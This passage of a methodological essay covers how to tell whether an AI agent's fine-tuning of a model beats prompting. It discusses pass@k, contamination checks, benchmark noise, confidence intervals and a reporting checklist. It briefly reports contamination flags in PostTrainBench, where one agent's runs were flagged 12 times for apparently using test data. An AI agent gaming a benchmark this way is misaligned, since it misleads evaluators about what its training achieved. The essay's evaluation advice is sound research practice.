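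Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions and then applied RL, which raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They argue that supervised fine-tuning causes the narrowing that other researchers blame on RL, because the model has already been trained on solutions to the same questions, leaving less to discover during RL.

That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. Those models' pretraining data may have included enough worked solutions to have a similar effect to SFT. The 1B model also had much more left to learn. 32 attempts may be too few for its base version to catch up, since some base models in the other study caught up only after hundreds. The gains were weaker on the harder MATH problems, and at the earliest checkpoints some runs failed to improve, depending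 on the random seed.

Model size and the type of task also affect whether the base model catches up. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base version on AIME however many answers were sampled. RL can evidently do more than improve reliability in some settings, so it makes sense to test for catch-up in each case.

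Agents mostly use SFT, often on a stronger model's answers, so another of Yue and colleagues' results is more relevant to them. A 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored clearly higher than its base model at every k they tested. They conclude that a student can learn new reasoning from its teacher. DeepSeek's training run was much larger than anything an agent can do in ten hours on one GPU, but this result shows that the RL results alone don't justify dismissing an agent's gain as elicitation.

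To apply this to an agent's model, an evaluator can sample 64 answers per question from both the trained and untrained models, using the best few-shot prompt for the untrained one and the same temperature for both. The evaluator should then draw 256 new answers from the untrained model to each question that it never got right but the trained model got right at least a fifth of the time. If none of the new answers to a question is correct, the untrained model's success rate on it is probably below about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If a group of questions that pass this test all need the same method, such as modular arithmetic, that is good evidence of a new skill. Unrelated questions are weaker evidence, because some will pass by chance.

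### How few words made the difference

Pass@k doesn't show what training changed in the answers. Zhang and colleagues studied this by having an RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B interfere with its base model. RL had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems.

Their procedure runs both models on the same text, one token at a time. When both models rank the same next token highest, the base model generates the next token as usual. When their top tokens differ, which happened at about 4% of positions, the trained model's token is used instead. The combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% interval: 77% to 109%).

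All of these combined answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening word. So they also forced the base model to start with "Alright" and let it write the rest itself. That raised pass@1 to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain.

Forcing the first word is a form of prompting, since anyone can put "Alright" at the start of the answer and let the model continue, so about a third of the gain was available without training. The base model often started calculating straight away or continued the chat template, and a better opening would help with both. Every version had the same prompt, so a few worked examples might also have recovered that third of the gain, or more.

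It is harder to say whether the other two-thirds are elicitation. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so it could clearly carry out most of the steps once steered in the right direction. But the intervention was larger than the remaining 4% suggests, because each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The procedure also needs the trained model at every position to determine where to intervene and what to write.

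Simple substitutes for those choices did much worse. With "Alright" at the start and the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, the score was 14.7%. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" after certain formulas lowered its score to 4.5%. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and no fixed rule the researchers tried reproduced their effect. RL had therefore taught the model to make good choices at particular moments, which the base model rarely did by itself. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL created reasoning that the base model could never produce.

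An easy addition to the prompted baseline is to control how answers begin. After an agent has trained a model, the evaluator can look at how the trained model's answers usually begin, force the untrained model to begin the same way, and measure how much of the gain this recovers. The few-shot prompt should stay in place so that the test measures what the opening adds to the examples.

### Use questions the agent never saw

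A model that has memorized the test can pass all of these checks, because it scores higher with and without examples and at every k. Only testing it on new questions will reveal the memorization.

Contamination is common enough in agent runs to need a routine check. In the PostTrainBench paper, Rank and colleagues report 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest score, received 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. The benchmark's penalty keeps flagged runs from inflating leaderboard scores, but the judge that flags them is a language model and may miss contaminated runs or flag clean ones.

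Test questions can also leak into pretraining, before the agent starts work. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes an experiment that put five copies of test questions from GSM8K and MBPP into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token pretraining run. By the end of the run, the advantage from the leak could be close to zero, but post-training on clean data brought it back. SFT raised scores only on the leaked tests, while RL also raised scores on similar tests that hadn't leaked.

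Part of the gain over few-shot prompting may come from memorized answers, even if the agent follows every rule and the untrained model's prompted score shows no sign of the leak. Since agents mostly use SFT, the natural check is a second test of the same skill. For instance, a model trained for HumanEval can be tested on MBPP, provided that the agent didn't also train it on MBPP.

The evaluator can also change the numbers in existing questions. If the cook now buys 4 boxes of 18 eggs and uses 9 eggs, the answer is 63, and a model that still answers 29 has memorized the original. Questions published after the base model's release are safer still. Either way, the evaluator also needs the untrained model's few-shot score on the new questions, because they may be harder for both models. If the gain over prompting is 15 points on the original test and 4 on an equally difficult new one, most of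 the original gain came from fitting that test.

### Five domains at once

The scores reported in *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents, come from questions the agent never sees. The agent has to improve a base model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code at the same time. It can choose the training data from Hugging Face and adjust a few settings, but the method is always one pass of SFT with LoRA. It has five rounds, each with about 30 minutes and $3. After each round, the agent sees its model's scores and answers on a separate set of tests and can revise its choices.

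Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best of the three agents. Across three base models and five domains, its checkpoints that scored highest on the visible tests gained an average of 2.3 points on the unseen ones. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model, lost 0.3.

The next table shows the best agent for each base model, which was Claude Code for the first two and Codex for Olmo. In the human-supervised runs, an agent collected the data and a person chose the entries to train on. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

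| Base model | Version | Math | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 65.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 65.0 | 45.2 |
| | Best agent | 61.0 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 | 46.9 |
| | Human-supervised | 72.5 | 25.9 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Untrained | 38.9 | 27.7 | 23.7 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| | Best agent | 34.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 19.6 | 39.3 | 32.2 |
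| | Human-supervised | 65.7 | 19.7 | 39.7 | 20.0 | 50.5 | 39.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Untrained | 71.1 | 22.7 | 32.4 | 18.3 | 48.0 | 38.5 |
| | Best agent | 69.5 | 24.9 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 49.9 | 38.7 |
| | Human-supervised | 68.0 | 24.4 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 48.9 | 39.7 |

Most of Claude Code's average gain of 2.3 points comes from Ministral. The gain averaged 5.3 points on Ministral, 1.7 on Qwen and almost nothing on Olmo. Medicine and code on Ministral alone account for 1.8 of the 2.3 points.

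Even the best agents made all three models worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues examined one of Claude Code's runs on Olmo, where the score fell by 20 points in the first round. The agent had picked short solutions because more of them fit into its limit on training tokens. This taught Olmo to write short answers, but it does better at mathematics with long ones. In the next round the agent switched to long reasoning and recovered the loss with a seventh as many examples.

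The supervised runs show that the other losses weren't inevitable either. When a person chose the entries, Ministral's mathematics score rose from 38.9% to 65.7%, although its science score fell by 8 points. The 27-point rise in mathematics came from a fairly small LoRA run, so the untrained model could probably do more mathematics than 38.9% suggests.

Later rounds often undid earlier progress. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and base model, the checkpoint that scored best on the visible tests came before the last round. But the agents showed little sign of overfitting to those tests. In the runs that Wang and colleagues plotted round by round, scores on the visible and unseen tests moved in the same direction, and in code the unseen score rose more.

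The paper also gives Claude Code's average gain as 9.2%, but this is an average of fifteen relative gains, so improvements on low starting scores count for more. By the same measure, CheetahClaw gained 2.9%, even though it lost points on average. The largest relative gain was 63%, when Claude Code fine-tuned Ministral for medicine and the score rose from 23.7% to 38.5%. Wang and colleagues note that the untrained model often failed to end its answer with an option letter, so part of this gain comes from better answer formatting.

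The unseen questions couldn't show whether a gain came from learning the answer format. In every domain except code, they come from the same dataset as the visible ones and need the same kind of answer, so a model that learns the format from one set also scores higher on the other. The agents were warned in their instructions that learning an answer format wouldn't raise their scores on the unseen tests, but in medicine it evidently did.

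The paper gives no few-shot scores for the untrained models. If worked examples in the prompt raised Ministral to 33% in medicine, for instance, the gain there would fall from 14.8 points to 5.5, and Claude Code's overall average gain would fall from 2.3 to 1.7. Checking all three models in all five domains would take fifteen few-shot evaluations and no training.

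## Measure the uncertainty and report the comparison

Claude Code's average gain of 2.3 points on the unseen questions in PARETORSI-GYM is small enough that a second run or a different set of questions could erase it. Chance affects a comparison between training and prompting through the test questions, the model's sampled answers, the examples in the prompt, the random seed of the training job, and the agent's decisions, which vary from run to run.

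### Which repeats measure which noise

| Source of noise | How to measure it | Size in real results |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Calculate it from the per-question results | About 4 points on AIME 2025 at 5% accuracy |
| Sampled answers | Same weights and prompt, new answers | Standard deviation of 1.5 points on GPQA, 0.25 on MATH |
| Choice of examples | Same weights, new draws of examples | Standard deviation of 2.3 points in Li and colleagues' tests |
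| Training seed | Same script and data, new seed | Oertell and colleagues saw one seed raise a score and another lower it |
| The agent | The whole run again from the starting model | Standard deviation of 9.6 points on GSM8K for Opus 4.6 |

The figures for sampled answers come from Lambert, who reports evaluating 14 models three times each. Scores on tasks with many steps are noisier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that a score on SWE-bench Verified could change by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

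Repeated runs capture noise only from the steps that are redone. Running the agent again also changes the training seed and the sampled answers, so the 9.6 points that Lim and colleagues measured over three runs include variation from the agent, training and sampling. Evaluating one finished checkpoint three times captures only the variation from sampling. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) says this about its own error bars and adds that measuring variation in training requires separate training runs.

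Reruns don't measure the noise from the choice of test questions, because every rerun uses the same ones. In Lim and colleagues' results, Opus 4.6 scored 3.33 ± 0.0 on AIME 2025, because each of the three models it trained solved one of the 30 problems. One right answer in 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from 0.1% to 17%, so the ± 0.0 understates the uncertainty.

Question noise matters only if the claim goes beyond the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. A claim that an agent made a model better at mathematics is about generalized accuracy, so it needs the wider interval.

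For a score p on n right-or-wrong questions, with one answer each, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. At 5% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 30) = 0.040, or 4 points. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from −3% to 13%. The negative lower end is impossible, which suggests the test is too small for this formula. A test like AIME needs an exact binomial interval, which gives the 0.1% and 17% above.

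### The standard error of a paired difference

When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is better, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever the per-question results are available. Here, d is the trained model's score on a question minus the prompted model's score. The table shows made-up results for ten questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

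| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Prompted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The standard error of the average difference is

SE = √( sum of (d − average d)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

Here the sum is 7 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 1.21 = 2.90, so SE = √(2.90 / 90) = 0.18. The trained model leads by 10 percentage points with a standard error of 18, so the lead is too small to show that the trained model is better.

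On a longer test, it is enough to count the questions on which the models disagree. Suppose that out of 200 questions, only the trained model gets 30 right and only the prompted model gets 20 right. They agree on the other 150, with 70 right and 80 wrong. The scores are 50% and 45%, and

SE = √( (30 + 20 − (30 − 20)² / 200) / (200 × 199) ) = 0.035.

The 95% interval for the 5-point lead is −1.9 to 11.9 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different tests would give a standard error of 5.0 points and an interval of −4.8 to 14.8.

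Sampling several answers per question makes the interval narrower. Each question's score becomes the share of its answers that are right, and the same formula applies. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to ten on a 198-question test lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further answers help less and less, because the noise from the questions remains. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the noise from the questions.

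An evaluator can also work out beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. To detect a true lead of δ four times out of five, the test needs about

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

questions, where v is the variance of d. With as much disagreement as in the 200-question example, v is about 0.25, and a 5-point lead takes roughly 780 questions.

All of this assumes the questions are independent. If a test has five versions of each problem with different numbers, a model tends to get them right or wrong together. The simplest correction is to average d within each group of five and treat each group as one question. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test a third of its correct size. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does paired and grouped comparisons from the output of standard evaluation software.

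### What a 5-point lead can show

Many papers publish only total scores, which rules out an exact paired calculation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score. In the 200-question example, both are 3.5 points. The next table applies this rule of thumb to a 5-point lead on four PostTrainBench tests, at roughly the accuracy that agents reached in March.

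| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval for a 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 5% | 4.0 | −3 to 13 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 30% | 3.6 | −2 to 12 |
| GPQA | 448 | 25% | 2.0 | 1 to 9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 50% | 1.4 | 2 to 8 |

The AIME interval is only a rough guide, for the reason given above. A 5-point lead on AIME amounts to one or two questions. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, typical pairs of models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 8 points to pass the usual significance test, but only by 2 to 4 points if the evaluator averages many answers per question.

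On GSM8K, the lead is probably real for the model in hand. It says little about the agent. Opus 4.6's models averaged 64.7% on GSM8K in Lim and colleagues' three runs. For an average of r runs with standard deviation s, the interval is

average ± t × s / √r,

where t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. It is larger than 1.96 because a few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With s = 9.6 and three runs, the interval is 64.7 ± 24 points. A sixth or seventh run would tell more about this agent than another thousand questions.

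Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 overall, against 18.1 for few-shot prompting. Rank and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.8 for the 23.2, over three runs, so its interval is 23.2 ± 4.5, or 18.7 to 27.7. The few-shot score falls just below that interval, but it has no error bar of its own, even though the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a different draw of examples could have changed the score. The interval also leaves out the noise from the choice of questions. The March result therefore makes it likely that Opus 4.6's average beats that few-shot run on those questions, but it doesn't show that the agent would beat another, equally reasonable prompt. The doubts about the prompts for BFCL and Gemma are a bigger problem than the noise.

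Even very noisy measurements can establish a large lead. Opus 4.6's BFCL score of 75.9 had a standard deviation of 17.8 points across its three runs. By the formula above, the interval is 75.9 ± 44, which runs past 100%, but its lower end of 32% is far above the few-shot score of 1.7%. The agent clearly taught the models to produce function calls that the scorer accepts, but how often it would succeed is much less certain. If one base model's score falls from 90% to zero, the run's BFCL average drops by more than 22 points.

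Some of the per-test error bars in that paper also need checking. GPT-5.4's score on AIME is 0.6 ± 1.8. Scores can't be negative, so three run averages with a mean of 0.6 can't have a standard deviation much above 1. The 1.8 may be the spread over individual base models, or it may be a mistake. The same doubt applies to the other per-test figures.

### How averages mislead

One test can raise a whole average, as BFCL did for Opus 4.6. *Athanor*, a much more careful study, reports a similar case. A team of four agents spent 104 hours training Qwen3-4B-Base on six skills at once. On questions the agents never saw, their model averaged 46.7 and the official instruct model 48.0. The paired 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.0 to +1.3, so the two are statistically indistinguishable, though the agents' model could still be up to 4 points worse. The agents' model scored higher on multi-step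 tasks in a simulated household (78.8 against 65.9), but lower on logic (63.7 against 81.0) and mathematics (29.7 against 42.2). Without the household tasks, its average is 4.2 points below the instruct model's.

Weights can make the smallest test the most influential. In PostTrainBench, AIME has more than twice the weight of GSM8K and far fewer questions, so one AIME question moves the overall score as much as 106 GSM8K questions. If all four base models happen to solve one more AIME problem, the average rises by about 0.75 points.

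Relative gains distort an average even more, as with the 9.2% reported in PARETORSI-GYM. Opus 4.6 roughly doubled the zero-shot scores on GSM8K, HumanEval and HealthBench, and raised the BFCL score from 1.5 to 75.9, a gain of 4,960%. The average relative gain over the seven tests is 878%, and BFCL accounts for four-fifths of it. If the untrained models had scored 3.0 on BFCL, the average would have been 517%. A 1.5-point difference in a near-zero starting score shouldn't change the headline figure that much, and it wouldn't if gains were reported in points.

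### Picking the best checkpoint or prompt after seeing the scores

The *Athanor* agents noticed in their records that keeping the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, so they evaluated 23 of their best checkpoints again. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The excess was 0.4 points on average and 1.1 at most.

That bias is small, but it reflects only luck in the sampled answers, since the repeats used the same questions. A checkpoint can also come first because it suits those questions, and only testing on new ones will show this. In *Athanor*, the operators handled both problems by deciding before the start to pick the final model by development scores and take the result from a separate hidden test.

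With smaller evaluations, the bias can be larger than the gains in dispute. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, compared each training run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five. The best was higher by 5.5 to 13.6 points, depending on the training method. Some of the difference is real, because some models got worse late in training. But each run had about 20 checkpoints with 100 trials each, so chance alone could add as much as about 9 points at a 50% success rate, according to the earlier formula for *k* equally good checkpoints.

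Agents also make this mistake while they work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs of agents trying to speed up the training of a small GPT model. Of the results that agents read as improvements, only 16% truly beat the run's best so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of them. In a chip-design task, the figures were 29% and 52%. An agent that fine-tunes a model and keeps whichever version last scored highest may also be following noise.

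Choosing the prompt by its test score inflates the baseline too, but the two errors cancel only if both sides had the same number of candidates with equally noisy scores. Choosing which test to report is another form of selection. If training made no difference on any of seven independent tests, at least one would still show a significant lead 16% of the time. For the 28 pairs of model and test in PostTrainBench, the chance would be 51%.

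Choosing checkpoints and prompts on separate development questions prevents this bias. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests splitting a test into a handful of questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. If the test is small, this split leaves too few questions for a precise final score. A quarter of 200 questions is 50, which gives a standard error of 7 points at 50% accuracy. The guidance says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. Taking the tuning questions from a training split or a similar dataset leaves the whole test for the final comparison.

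A fixed rule still helps if someone has already looked at the test scores. The report can give the average over all nine prompts and the score of the last checkpoint, whatever they are.

### A reporting checklist

A report of agent-driven fine-tuning should include:

- the exact starting model, the test and its version, and the number of questions
- every prompt in full, with the chat template, decoding settings, output limit and parser
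- the share of unreadable answers for each score
- the trained model's lead over the best prompt in points, with a 95% interval and a note of which noise it covers
- the score of every agent run, including failed and disqualified ones
- the number of checkpoints and prompts tried, and the questions used to choose among them
- the score on each test beside any average, with the weights
- the data, compute, tokens and human help that each side received
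- the results of the contamination checks
- the per-question answers and the agent's logs, so that others can rescore them

The example below is invented and uses one starting model and a test of 1,000 questions. The same agent wrote the best prompts when instructed to change only the prompt. It used development questions to choose both its prompts and its checkpoints. "Standard" decoding means a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and at most 2,048 tokens.

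| Version | Score (95% interval) | Prompt | Decoding | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, zero-shot | 12 (11–13) | Question in chat template | Standard | 4 answers per question | $4 |
| Untrained, few-shot | 45 (42–48) | 8 examples, no template | Standard | 9 prompts, 1 answer each | $9 |
| Untrained, best prompted | 49 (45–53) | Up to 32 examples, chosen by the agent | Standard | 5 agent runs | $250 |
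| Trained | 57 (52–62) | Question in chat template | Standard | 5 agent runs | $250 |
| Trained, with examples | 58 (53–63) | The same 8 examples, in the template | Standard | The same 5 models | $20 extra |
| Official instruct model | 71 (69–73) | Question in chat template | Developer's settings | 4 answers per question | $4 |

The important result is the 8-point lead of the trained models over the best prompts. The intervals for those two scores overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the lead is real, because the models answered the same questions. The lead needs its own interval. Suppose the standard deviation across runs is 3.0 points for training and 1.5 for prompting, and the paired standard error over the questions, after averaging each side's runs, is 1.0. Then

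SE = √(3.0² / 5 + 1.5² / 5 + 1.0²) = 1.8.

Multiplying by 2.78 gives 5.0, so the interval for the lead runs from 3 to 13 points. This interval is slightly too wide because the last term still contains a little of the run noise. The row with examples completes the crossed design. When both versions have the same examples, the lead over the few-shot score is 13 points.

To support a claim about the agent's choices, the comparison also needs a row for a fixed recipe. *Athanor* includes one, the starter code run with its default settings, which raised the base model's score on the hidden questions from 8.7 to 20.4. The agents reached 46.7, though they probably used far more compute.

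The wording of the conclusion should match the strength of the evidence. These sentences, also with invented figures, could serve as models.

Researchers could report a weak result like this: "On 200 questions, the model from a single agent run scored 50%, and the untrained model scored 45% with a few-shot prompt. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 12 points, so we cannot tell whether training did better than prompting."

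Researchers could report a moderate result like this: "Over five runs, the agent's models averaged 57%, 8 points more than the prompts the same agent found with equal resources (95% interval: 3 to 13). Training beat prompting for this starting model on this test, but we have not tried other models or tests."

A report of a strong result might read, "On questions published after the starting models' release, the agent's models beat the best prompts found with equal resources by 15 points (95% interval: 10 to 20), with a clear lead for each of three starting models. The lead was 13 points when both the starting and fine-tuned models were given worked examples, and training on shuffled answers produced no gain over prompting. Training on correct answers therefore improved performance beyond what the best prompts we found achieved."
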